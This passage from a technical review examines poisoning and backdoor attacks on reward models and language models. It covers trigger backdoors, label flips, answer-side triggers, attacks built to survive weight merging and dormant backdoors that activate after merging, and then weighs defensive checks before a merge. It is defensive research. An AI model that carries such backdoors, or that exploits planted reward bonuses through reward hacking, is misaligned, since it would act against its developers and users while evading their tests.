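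Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that does use a learned reward model. Of their experiments, this is the closest to a pipeline with a merged reward model. A Llama-3.2-3B policy gave harmful answers to 65.5% of requests with unseen triggers at a 1% dose and 75.4% at 10%. The corresponding rates for the rare word were 43.7% and 49.4%.

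So an attack reached the policy at a fifth of the poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr had needed. Differences in experimental design may explain some of the gap. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had already found that narrow backdoors need less poison. Dutta and colleagues also used a language model to count harmful answers, while Rando and Tramèr looked at average reward. Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure also comes from one attack on one set of models in 2023.

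A separate reward model seems to give a little protection. On Gemma-2B, the success rate on unseen triggers was 57.3% with PPO and 61.7% with DPO at the lower dose, and 69.2% and 76.0% at the higher dose. Dutta and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO is easier to poison, which agrees with *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), a study of label flips against DPO.

Dates can act as triggers in a similar way. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) also trained policies mainly with DPO and measured no separate reward models. In one experiment, every prompt stated the current year, which was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned records and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. They then tested years that had not appeared in training. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for 2020 and 2021 but 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, so a developer who tested only past dates would have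 missed the problem.

A reworded trigger works less reliably than the exact wording. In another experiment on the same model, the exact trigger sentence lowered helpfulness by 48 points, while six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19 points.

These results show that controlling the policy's training prompts is a much weaker defence when the trigger is an angry tone, a common topic or a recent year. Ordinary training sets include prompts with these features, and removing those prompts would leave the policy untrained on requests that real users make.

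Poisoning can also compromise training that doesn't use a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the reward model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in RLVR training also plants a backdoor that bypasses a policy's safety training.

### Planting a biased preference

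An attacker can bias a reward model's preferences by flipping labels, without using a trigger. Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model favour or reject one chosen answer, and they measured the effect on both the reward model and the policy. Their reward model for language was built on LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset with 30,000 pairs. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave the attack a 100% success rate. The attack worked both for promoting the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and for demoting the one it scored highest. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed. They had the resources for only one run of this experiment.

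The policy also learned the poisoned preference. A clean policy chose a randomly picked target answer less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

Wu and colleagues attribute the ease of the attack to the dataset, which has a limited range of prompts and answers with many near-duplicates. An attacker who flips the labels of the answers most like the target therefore controls most of what the reward model learns about it. Other kinds of data were more resistant, so the 0.3% figure reflects repetitive data more than reward models in general. On three simulated robot-control tasks, flipping 10% of labels to promote a target succeeded about 90% of the time in one task and just over 50% in the other two. Against a neural network trained on Amazon product ratings, the attacker had to flip 5% of labels to succeed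 every time.

A few people may be able to supply even the larger doses of poisoned data. The full safety dataset has about 330,000 pairs labeled by only 70 annotators, so the average annotator supplied 1.4% of the labels. Wu and colleagues calculate that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of them.

*RLHFPoison*, whose length attack appeared earlier as an example of a slant that safety tests miss, measured the effect on both models. In its main experiment, flipping 5% of labels lengthened the policy's average answer by 36%, from 63.1 to 85.6 tokens (words or word fragments). The change in the reward model looked much smaller. On fixed test pairs, it preferred the longer answer 50.2% of the time, up from 41.5%. By that measure, it had lost its preference for short answers without gaining one for long answers.

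A cruder version of the attack, which did less to preserve safety, shows the mismatch more clearly. It moved the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer by only another 1.5 points, to 51.7%, but the policy's average answer reached 116 tokens. A test on fixed pairs measures how often the longer answer wins, but not by how much, or how the reward model scores answers that the policy has yet to write. If a slant of a few points remains in a merged reward model on such a test, the developer can't assume that the policy's slant will also be small.

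### How the effect grows with the dose

Fu and colleagues looked for a general relation between the amount of poison and its effect. They planted a backdoor that makes a policy mention a particular company, politician or issue, varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5%, and recorded how often the name appeared. The logarithm of that frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, the fit was

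$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data, both written as fractions. The line accounts for 97% of the variation. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so the fit gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a 1% dose and 4.5% at 3%.

In this example, a 1% dose puts the name in one answer out of 400, which is too few to support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change a policy's behaviour dramatically. It is better supported that smaller doses have smaller effects, with no obvious threshold in the fitted range below which the effect disappears.

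The line also forecasts poorly. For the same model and the name Trump, it predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% dose, where the measured increase was 86 percentage points. The increase also varied widely between models. At a 3% dose, averaged over four planted names, it was less than one point for Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family, so larger models are not reliably less vulnerable.

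Fu and colleagues' dose curve doesn't apply to merged models, because they mixed poisoned and clean records before training, whereas a merge mixes the weights afterwards. On their Tesla line, cutting the dose from 5% to 1% reduces the frequency about 300-fold, but we can't assume that merging five models has the same effect.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, approach the dose from theory. They study DPO, but they show that the central step also holds for a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features. In that case, take one preference pair and let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the honest label. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the pair's contribution to the gradient is

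$$-(1-p)\,d \;\;\text{with the honest label}, \qquad p\,d \;\;\text{with the flipped label}$$

The difference is d, whatever the value of p. Each flip therefore changes the gradient by a fixed amount, however well trained the model is. To make training settle on the weights that the attacker wants, the flips have to cancel the pull of the original data at those weights. For a simplified class of policies trained with DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that the number of flips k must satisfy

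$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where g is the pull of the clean data at the attacker's target and β is a constant in the DPO loss. The bound is only a minimum, and an attack that meets it can still fail.

On this account, the number of poisoned records an attack needs depends on how strongly the honest records contradict it, and is not a fixed percentage of the dataset. 212 examples may have been enough for Rando and Tramèr because no honest record contained their secret word. The account also suggests that the preferences that take the fewest records to plant are about things honest labellers rarely compared, such as an obscure product. A general benchmark is also least likely to test those preferences.

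### Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the answer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and a trigger can be in either. The backdoors described so far have the trigger in the prompt, which the developer chooses during reinforcement learning. An answer-side trigger is a phrase, format or tone in the answer that raises its score. The policy writes the answers, so the developer cannot clean them beforehand.

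An answer-side trigger can reach the policy even if the training prompts contain no trigger and the attacker doesn't know any of them. When the policy happens to produce the favoured feature, the reward model scores that answer above the alternatives, and training makes similar answers more likely. Accidental flaws in a reward model cause reward hacking in the same way. After training, the policy uses the feature on ordinary prompts, so a trigger in the reward model becomes a biased preference in the finished assistant.

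In *RLHFPoison*, flipping 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks raised the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%. The clean policy used them rarely, but often enough for training to reward them.

In reinforcement learning, a poisoned reward can reinforce a feature only if the model sometimes produces it. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) make this a condition of their attack on image generators in *The Alignment Illusion*, and they checked how often the planted concept appeared before poisoning. If one answer in 10,000 has the feature, a run that scores a million answers will reward it about a hundred times, but a long string of random characters will probably never appear. DPO does not have this limit because the attacker supplies the preferred examples directly.

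When Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data, the reward models preferred images with the planted concept in 88% to 100% of test pairs, compared with 8% to 56% without poisoning. The attack's success rate on the image generators reached 96.9%. In the more restricted version of the attack, the contributor supplies only images, and honest annotators compare and label them.

They explain how a small preference can have a large effect in reinforcement learning. Some algorithms normalise rewards across a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the score normalisation described earlier. If 16 answers would otherwise get equal rewards, a bonus planted on one of them has the same effect whether it is 0.01 or 10. Real rewards are seldom exactly equal, so the size of the bonus usually matters. But on prompts where the honest scores are nearly tied, a tiny bonus can determine what the policy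 learns.

A planted bonus for something in the answer may also apply to many unrelated prompts. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave unpoisoned LLaMA-7B reward models pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. The models picked the right answer for a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for an answer 49.4% of the time, while people scored about 82% on both. Reward models whose scores depend so little on the prompt could easily apply a bonus planted in one subject to another, although the researchers didn't test this. They also found that policies trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful answers.

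### How selection amplifies a small slant

Best-of-N shows the amplification most simply, because it involves no training. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers have some feature, such as praise for a product, and the reward model always ranks those answers first. If the developer draws 16 answers and keeps the best, the result lacks the feature only when all 16 lack it:

$$1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.815$$

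The feature appears in 81.5% of the selected answers, although the policy has not changed. If only 0.1% of the policy's answers contain the feature, best-of-16 selection raises that to 1.6%. For rare features, best-of-N selection multiplies the frequency by roughly N.

Most planted preferences would be weaker than that. If honest scores follow a normal distribution and the feature adds a fixed bonus of half a standard deviation, the share of selected answers with the feature rises from 10% to 20%. With a bonus of a full standard deviation, it rises to 34%. In both cases many answers without the feature still win, so someone who reads a few selected answers could easily miss the slant.

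Training the policy on the selected answers compounds the effect. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies this kind of training with a reward model poisoned to favour one sentiment about a named entity. The policy produces 32 answers to each prompt and is then trained on the highest-scoring ones, and this cycle runs three times. The study tests the reward model on pairs of answers and measures the sentiment of the policy's answers.

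Such a loop can spread a feature quickly if the reward model always ranks answers containing it first. A feature in 1% of answers appears in 27.5% of the selected answers after the first round. If the policy learns to reproduce it at that rate, it appears in more than 99.9% of the selected answers after the second. A real policy would not copy its training data so exactly, and a weaker bonus would take more rounds.

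Diluting the bonus slows this process but doesn't reverse it. If a merge cut a bonus of one standard deviation to a fifth of its size, best-of-16 would select an answer with the feature about 13.5% of the time instead of 34%. That is still above the original 10%, and each further round of training on the selected answers would start from the higher rate.

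## Whether poison survives averaging

Averaging n reward models equally multiplies each contributor's task vector by 1/n. This dilution removed a backdoor completely in some experiments, but in others the backdoor survived at nearly full strength. The results depend on whether the attacker expected a merge, how many models the researchers merged, and what they counted as a success. Very few of these experiments used reward models, so it helps to first work out how dilution should affect a reward model's score.

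### What dilution does to a score

Suppose that one contributor's reward model adds a bonus of B points to harmful answers when a trigger is present, and the other n − 1 models are clean. If the task vectors are short, averaging weights is much like averaging scores, so the merged model keeps a bonus of about B/n. The harmful answer wins whenever

$$m < \frac{B}{n}$$

where m is the honest margin, the number of points by which a clean model prefers the harmless answer. The table shows what happens if B is 6 and the honest margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of one point and a standard deviation of one point.

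| Reward models in the merge | Bonus that remains | Pairs in which the harmful answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 57.9% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 34.5% |
| No poison | 0 | 15.9% |

Halving the six-point bonus lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, because six points is far more than the attack needs. With ten models the rate falls to 34.5%, which is still more than double the clean rate, though it might be mistaken for a failed attack.

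Diluting a backdoor tends to change a text-generating model's behavior more abruptly than a reward model's scores. A text-generating model starts either a refusal or a harmful reply, and the later words follow from the first few. If the diluted backdoor is slightly too weak to change those first words, the whole reply stays harmless and the measured success rate can drop to zero. A reward model with the same weakened backdoor would still score the harmful answer higher than it deserves.

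### Merges that removed a backdoor

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, attacked language models that act as judges. Their main judge reads an answer, comments on it and grades it from 1 to 5. It is closer to a reward model than the models in most of the evidence, although it writes its grade as text. The attacker also controls one of the models being graded, which puts the trigger in every answer. Poisoning 10% of the judge's training data raised the average grade of the attacker's model from 1.51 to 4.9, and the share of its answers that got the top grade from 0% to 93.8%.

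They then averaged the judge's weights equally with those of a second judge, trained to choose the better of two answers. The share of top grades fell back to 0%, and the average grade fell to 1.62. The merged judge also agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 53.8% of clean answers, up from 45.0%.

Dilution alone seems unlikely to explain this result, because Tong and colleagues poisoned both judges, apparently with the same rare word as the trigger. If the two backdoors had changed the weights in the same way, averaging would have preserved their full effect. They presumably changed the weights differently, because one judge was trained to write a grade and the other to name a winner. Two poisoned reward models would both produce a score, so their backdoors would be more likely to reinforce each other.

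Merging did not lower the inflated grades from a weaker attack in the same experiments. The attacker could add the trigger to training answers that already had top grades, but could not change any labels. The poisoned judge gave the attacker's model an average grade of 2.33, compared with 1.31 from a clean judge. After the merge, the average was 2.38. The success rate did not reflect this inflation because it counts only top grades, and it was 1.25% both before and after merging. The averages come from only 80 test prompts, but the merged judges in the two stronger attacks gave lower averages of about 1.6. Merging seems to have removed a large inflation but left a small one. Inflation of that size could still change which answers a reward model scores highest.

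Arora, He and colleagues had already proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). The developer averages a suspect model with others, which takes very little compute. Tong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that merging works against backdoors in language tasks.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for dilution in *RogueMerge*, although the paper is mainly about how to defeat dilution. They used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in a language model, then merged that model with three clean models built on the same base, Llama-3-8B. The trigger made the model write a target string every time before merging, but never afterwards, under any of the four merging methods in their main comparison. Only exact matches counted, so a merged model that came close to writing the string would also have scored zero.

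Poison added by ordinary fine-tuning survived merging better when the attacker wanted a general tendency instead of an exact string. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to obey instructions hidden in its input. Merges of clean models did this 29.5% of the time on average, and merges with one poisoned member did it 42.8% of the time. In another test, the attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. On prompts unlike the attacker's training data, the rate rose from 27.0% to 39.9%. The effect was much smaller in the other half of each test, with rises of about four points and one point. But a biased preference is more like a general tendency than an exact string, so the zeros for ordinary backdoors are a poor guide to whether it would survive merging.

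### Attacks that anticipate a merge

An attacker who expects a merge can design the poison to keep working after other models dilute it. BadMerging (2024) and LoBAM (2024) showed that a backdoor in one image classifier can survive merging, and Merge Hijacking (2025) showed the same for language models that classify text, according to the summary in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

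A classifier picks from a fixed list of categories, so a backdoor only has to push an input across one boundary. A model that writes text has to get a whole sequence of words right, and Zhang and colleagues argue that small disturbances from the merge build up along the sequence. When they adapted the older attacks to their four-model merges, Merge Hijacking had a 0% success rate throughout. LoBAM succeeded 6% to 45% of the time on prompts like the attacker's own and 25% to 74% of the time on prompts from other tasks.

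The RogueMerge attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time under the same exact-match test. The attacker supplied one of the four models and did not know the merging method, the coefficients or the other three contributions. The backdoor also worked on tasks that only the clean models had been trained on, such as mathematics.

The attack was somewhat weaker on the two Qwen models tested. On Qwen-2.5-7B it succeeded 73% of the time on prompts like the attacker's and 88.7% of the time on others, and on a Qwen3 model its overall success rate was 79.2%. On Granite3.3-8B it succeeded every time.

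Keeping the exact base model secret may not do much to protect a merge. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by preparing the attack on the original Llama-3 and then merging the result with models fine-tuned from a modified version of it. The attack's success rate fell only from 99.3% to 84.3%. Checking the merged model's quality would not have revealed the attack either, because the merge with the backdoor averaged 132% of the base model's performance on the merged tasks, compared with 123% for a merge of clean models.

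### Poison that appears only after merging

Some backdoors have no effect until the model is merged. Chen and colleagues built language models that refused every harmful test request when run alone, with or without the trigger. When each was merged with one or two clean models, the trigger made the merged model comply with 86% to 96% of the requests, counting any reply without the usual words of refusal as compliance. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies were actually harmful, the rate was 72% to 86%.

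They explain this in terms of distance. The safe region is the set of all weights at which the model refuses a triggered request. If merging moves the weights by at most a distance ρ, a model further than ρ from the region's edge is still inside it after the merge. A model with a dormant backdoor must therefore start inside the region but within ρ of the edge, and merging with the clean models moves it across the edge.

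In a related attack, one attacker supplies both models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of language models so that the merged model gave harmful answers to 72% to 85% of harmful requests, with no trigger. Merges of the unaltered pairs did so for 2% to 24% of requests. The alteration had some effect even before merging, raising one Llama 2 model's rate from 3.1% to 26.3%.

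No one seems to have tried either attack on reward models. If merging only averaged the scores, the merged model could not give a bonus that no contributor's model gives. Such a bonus would have to come from the differences between averaging weights and averaging scores, and those differences grow with the length of the task vectors. A score ensemble avoids the problem because each model runs with the weights the developer tested, which is another reason to prefer one when the contributors are strangers.

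### The number of models and their coefficients

Chen and colleagues also tested their attack against the equal averaging that Arora and colleagues had proposed. They merged between two and seven models, always including the poisoned one. In a separate test, they added every task vector at full strength, with a coefficient of 1. The table shows how often the merged model complied with harmful requests.

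| Models merged | Coefficient in an equal average | Equal average, with trigger | Coefficient of 1, with trigger | Coefficient of 1, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.67% | 95.83% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.5% | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.67% | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.17% | 95% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0% | 95% | 24.17% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0% | 93.33% | 92.5% |

With up to five models, the attack hardly weakened when every coefficient stayed at 1, so it was the smaller coefficients in the equal average that weakened it, not the extra models alone. The last two rows are weaker evidence for this, because adding six or seven full task vectors damaged the model's safety even without a trigger.

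Most of the drop came between three models and four, when the coefficient fell by a quarter and the success rate fell by about four fifths. One would expect such an abrupt change from a model that writes text. If a reward model's bonus shrank in proportion to the coefficient, it would also fall by a quarter at that step, and a seventh of it would still remain after merging seven models.

Success declined more slowly with RogueMerge. Its backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time when one of the four merged models was poisoned. When the goal was to make the model answer harmful requests, success fell from 88% to 63.8% as the number of merged models grew to five. Zhang and colleagues tested coefficients between 0.25 and 0.4 for the poisoned model, which they describe as the usual range, and found slightly lower success at the low end. They consider a coefficient of 0.1 unrealistic because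 the model would then contribute too little of its skill.

That reasoning applies to specialists. Merging a mathematics model with a medical one requires a large enough share of each, as the coefficients recommended for *DogeRM* also suggest. Reward models that all judge general quality can have much smaller shares, because each one reinforces what the others have learned. Ramé and colleagues averaged six models at about 0.17 each and got a reward model better than any of the six. A developer with ten similar contributions could weight each at 0.1, outside the range where RogueMerge's success is documented. Dilution is therefore more useful against poisoning when developers average similar reward models than when they combine specialists.

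It still has two weaknesses. As with averaged scores, adding contributors does not help if the malicious share stays the same. The attacks in these papers were also not designed to survive very small coefficients, and Chen and colleagues expect that further work could strengthen theirs at such coefficients.

Some merging methods don't divide every change by n. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If only the attacker made a large change to a weight, there may be no other changes to average it with, so it enters the merged model without being divided by n.

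Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They adapted the Merge Hijacking attack to produce harmful replies and merged the poisoned model with two clean ones. With Task Arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors, the attack succeeded 6.67% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83% on Gemma-2-9B. With TIES-Merging, it succeeded 91.67% of the time on both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LoBAM was also about twice as successful under TIES-Merging as under Task Arithmetic. A developer who relies on dilution should use a plain average, or at least check how much of a change made by only one contributor survives the merge.

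### A slant that every member shares

Dilution depends on the other models not having the same flaw. Write each reward model's score as the true quality r*, plus a slant b that all the models share, plus an error eᵢ of its own. Suppose that the first model also contains a planted bonus d. The average of n scores is then

$$R = r^{*} + b + \frac{d}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the models' individual errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the random error in the average of n models has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging nine models instead of using one cuts a bonus found in only one of them to a ninth and the random error to a third, but leaves a slant they all share unchanged. The slant is then three times as large relative to the random error, so averaging can make a reward model more consistently wrong.

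Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a growing ensemble keeps any bias its members share. They use this theorem to explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. They add that models fine-tuned from the same base may make related mistakes. The theorem covers averaged scores, not averaged weights, and they ran no ensemble experiments. But weight averaging requires a common base, so a merged reward model cannot avoid flaws that come from that base.

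In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested merging on scalar reward models that shared a slant. The slant came from the answers being compared, not from dishonest labels. They trained a language model to respond to prompts containing a certain common phrase by usually writing either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. A check with human labellers gave 36.05% and 1.31%. The labellers were judging quality, but a reward model trained on their choices could not separate quality from the presence of the word.

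Hahm and colleagues tested the reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers that were nearly the same except that one used the word "AI". A single reward model preferred the "AI" version in 76.9% of pairs. A merged reward model, made with the WARM method from the same preference data, preferred it in 96.8%. Four outside reward models not trained on this data preferred it in only 13% to 30%, so the preference came from the data, not the test.

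The average scores suggest why the merge did worse. The single model scored answers with the word 0.61 points higher on average and the merged model 0.64, so merging barely changed the average slant. If the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, these figures imply that their standard deviation fell from about 0.83 to 0.35. The merged model favors answers with the word more often because less random variation hides the slant. The two models' scores may not be on exactly the same scale, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction. It also fits WARM's theory, in which a feature that every training run learns keeps its full strength.

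Reinforcement learning with the merged reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from about 19% to 100%. The share rose faster than with the other two robust methods tested, which peaked at 59% and 67% but also improved the answers less. These figures overstate the reward model's effect, because the policy itself still linked the word to good answers. Best-of-N selection raised the share even with the four outside reward models. When Hahm and colleagues trained clean policies on a single slanted reward model, the share rose much less. Qwen3-4B started at 10.0% and ended at 21.4%, while Llama-3.2-3B went from 11.0% to 15.0%. The test on matched pairs is better evidence about the merge.

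An attacker can exploit this without supplying a reward model. In another of their experiments, slanted pairs made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset, and best-of-N selection amplified the slant about as much as with the original data. If several contributors train on the same public dataset, someone who poisons it can reach all their models at once. The developer would see n separate contributions, but averaging them would reduce that slant no more than using a single model. Asking contributors which base model and preference data they used is an easy way to find such overlaps, if they answer honestly.

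### Why the results differ

| Test | Poisoned members | Prepared for a merge | Members | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, judges | Both | No | 2 | Top grade, written as text | 93.8% before merging, 0% after |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | One | No | 4 | Exact string in the reply | 100% before, 0% after |
| Zhang and colleagues, RogueMerge | One | Yes | 4 | Exact string in the reply | 99–100% after |
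| Chen and colleagues, equal average | One | Yes | 2 to 7 | A reply that does not refuse | 91.67% with two, 0% with six or more |
| Hahm and colleagues, WARM | All, through shared data | No | Several | The slanted answer scores higher | 76.9% for a single model, 96.8% for the merge |

The cleanest comparison is between the two tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same base model, other contributors, merging methods and definition of success. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to nearly 100% when the attacker prepared for the merge. Dilution therefore works well against someone who poisoned a model without expecting a merge, such as a stranger whose backdoored model the developer downloads. It offers much less protection in a pipeline that openly invites contributions for merging, because every attacker knows to expect a merge.

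Different definitions of success also explain why Merge Hijacking never worked in Zhang and colleagues' four-model merges, while Chen and colleagues' version succeeded 72.5% to 93.3% of the time when they merged the poisoned model with one clean model. Zhang and colleagues required an exact string, but Chen and colleagues accepted any reply that did not refuse. Chen and colleagues also merged fewer models.

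The last row differs from the others because its merge contains no clean models. Adding more models would help against a single poisoned contributor, but here it would only make the slant more consistent.

### What remains untested in reward models

*Alignment Tampering* covers the case where every model is slanted, but not the case where one poisoned scalar reward model is merged with several clean ones. Under the theories discussed earlier, merging one poisoned model with four clean ones would leave either 20% or 4% of a planted bonus, though an attacker who prepared for the merge might preserve all of it.

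Results from text models could also overstate the safety of dilution. A backdoor in a text model has to survive small errors that build up from word to word. A reward model reads the whole answer and produces one number, so errors don't build up this way to disrupt a planted preference. An attack like RogueMerge might be easier to build for a reward model, although no one appears to have tried.

It is also unclear whether the position of the trigger matters. Most of these attacks put the trigger in the prompt. *BadJudge* put it in the answer, where a policy could learn to produce it, but its merge test used only rare words. *BadJudge* also used triggers based on writing style and sentence structure, which gave the attacker's answers a top grade 62.5% and 87.5% of the time, respectively, before any merge. These triggers matter more for reinforcement learning because a policy is much more likely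 to produce a style by chance than a rare word, but they were not tested after merging.

An experiment on reward models should report the bonus in points that remains after averaging, divided by the standard deviation of honest scores for the same prompt. A success rate on fixed pairs can miss a bonus that the policy would still exploit. If experiments measured this for two, five and ten contributors, a developer could work out how many honest models are needed to bring a planted preference below a chosen limit. For now, the 1/n in the averaging formula is only a rough guide, and it assumes that the attacker has not prepared for averaging.

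## Checking a contribution before it is merged

Dilution offers little protection against attackers who expect a merge, so a developer who invites contributions has to inspect each one before merging it. Starting with the checks that take the least work saves effort, because a contribution that fails one doesn't need the rest. No result is conclusive, because a poisoned model can pass every check and a clean one can fail.

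### Provenance and training data

A developer should first ask who trained the reward model, from which base and on which data. This takes a few emails and can reveal datasets that several contributors share. The developer can check the claimed base by subtracting its weights from the submission's, which should leave a fairly short task vector. A contributor can still lie about the trainer or the data, or may have used poisoned data without knowing it.

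A developer that has access to the data and already has a reward model it trusts can run a much stronger check. It can group the new records by the words in their prompts, then count how often the trusted model agrees with the labels in each group. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest poisoned dataset, 212 records contained the secret word, all with swapped labels. Their clean 7B model agreed with about 73% of honest labels, so it would agree with about 57 of those 212 labels instead of the expected 155. The standard deviation from chance alone is about six records, so the word would stand out even among tens of thousands of others.

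This count fails when no single word marks the poisoned records. Dutta and colleagues chose angry phrasing as a trigger partly because rare words are easy to detect. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list triggers based on sentence structure, writing style, topic, punctuation and the sequence of turns in a conversation. A developer can group records by any of these features, but must first think of the feature to check.

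The developer can also ignore the contributor's weights and train a new reward model on the contributor's data. This requires a full training run, and any poison in the data will enter the new model, but it discards any changes the contributor made directly to the weights.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The next check measures how often the reward model ranks the better answer first on pairs the contributor has never seen. It needs only two forward passes per pair. It catches incompetent training, a damaged file or a last layer with the wrong sign, and it may catch large-scale label flipping. Private pairs are better than a public benchmark because a contributor can train on the benchmark.

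Good accuracy is no evidence against a backdoor. Suppose that a poisoned reward model behaves exactly like a clean one unless the trigger is present, and let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. Then

$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{poisoned}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}\big| \le q$$

If the trigger is a secret word that never appears in the test, q is zero and the two accuracies are identical, however harmful the backdoor is. A larger test hardly helps, because if one real prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it.

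*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on past customers and finds it accurate, but the supplier sells applicants a tiny change to their form that guarantees approval. No past customer made that change, so the bank's test can't reveal the backdoor.

Breaking accuracy down by category can expose a biased preference that an overall average hides, but models that haven't been poisoned often look bad on this check too. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories, each pairing a good answer with a flawed one. For the legal and policy questions, two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure.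 Liu and colleagues then tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs.

The models' average accuracies ranged from 67.53% to 84.07%, but five of the eight fell below 50% in at least one category. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the worst result, on answers stripped of appropriate caveats, where it scored the good answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.43%). FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the outside model that NC Research merged into its own, scored 40% in the same category.

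A reviewer who found a score of 21% in a stranger's contribution might reasonably suspect that someone had deliberately trained the model to favor overconfident legal advice. Comparing it with other models helps only a little. The eight models averaged 60% on the missing caveats, which makes 21% unusual, but their scores also varied widely, from 34% to 98%, in one category of answers that rely on fake or unsupported authority. A low score doesn't establish intent, but it is a reason to question the contributor, or to leave the model out because it is bad at something that matters.

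### Paired probes

A paired probe changes one feature of an answer and measures how the score moves. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, comes with probes for length, confident tone, formatting, flattery and repetition. For the length probe, for example, both answers have the same content but one is three to four times as long. If δᵢ is the score of the changed answer minus the score of the plain one in pair i, the library reports the effect size

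$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\delta)}{\text{standard deviation}(\delta)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale of each model's scores, so a developer can compare d across contributors. With n pairs, the average shift is d√n standard errors from zero. With 100 pairs, an effect of 0.2 is therefore two standard errors from zero, which is enough to notice. A developer who tests hundreds of features at that threshold should expect false alarms by chance. Biases that nobody planted will also show up, as they did in RewardHackBench.

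Developers can write their own test pairs, which is probably the most useful check for a biased preference before a merge. The obvious features to test are those that someone would benefit from planting, such as company names, politicians and medical recommendations. Each test requires a few hundred forward passes and the time to write the pairs.

Testing for a trigger in the prompt requires a slightly different method, because changing the prompt can shift every answer's score by the same amount. The developer should keep two answers fixed, add the suspected trigger to the prompt, and check whether the gap between their scores changes. The correct trigger has an obvious effect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a public 7B reward model with a known backdoor. The trigger reversed 92.5% of 1,580 preferences that the model had originally got right.

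Probing a contributed model does not reveal harmful behaviour that depends on a trigger unless the probes include that trigger. Zhang and colleagues built malicious language models whose harmful behaviour depended on a trigger. When they probed these models without the trigger before merging, the rates of harmful behaviour were within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

A version that takes more compute automates the search for bad answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly. Answers that exploit a planted bonus would fit the same pattern if only one contributor's model had the bonus. In their tests, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation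 for the answers that the search found (−0.70). It is therefore worth reading the answers on which the models disagree strongly, even though small disagreements are mostly noise.

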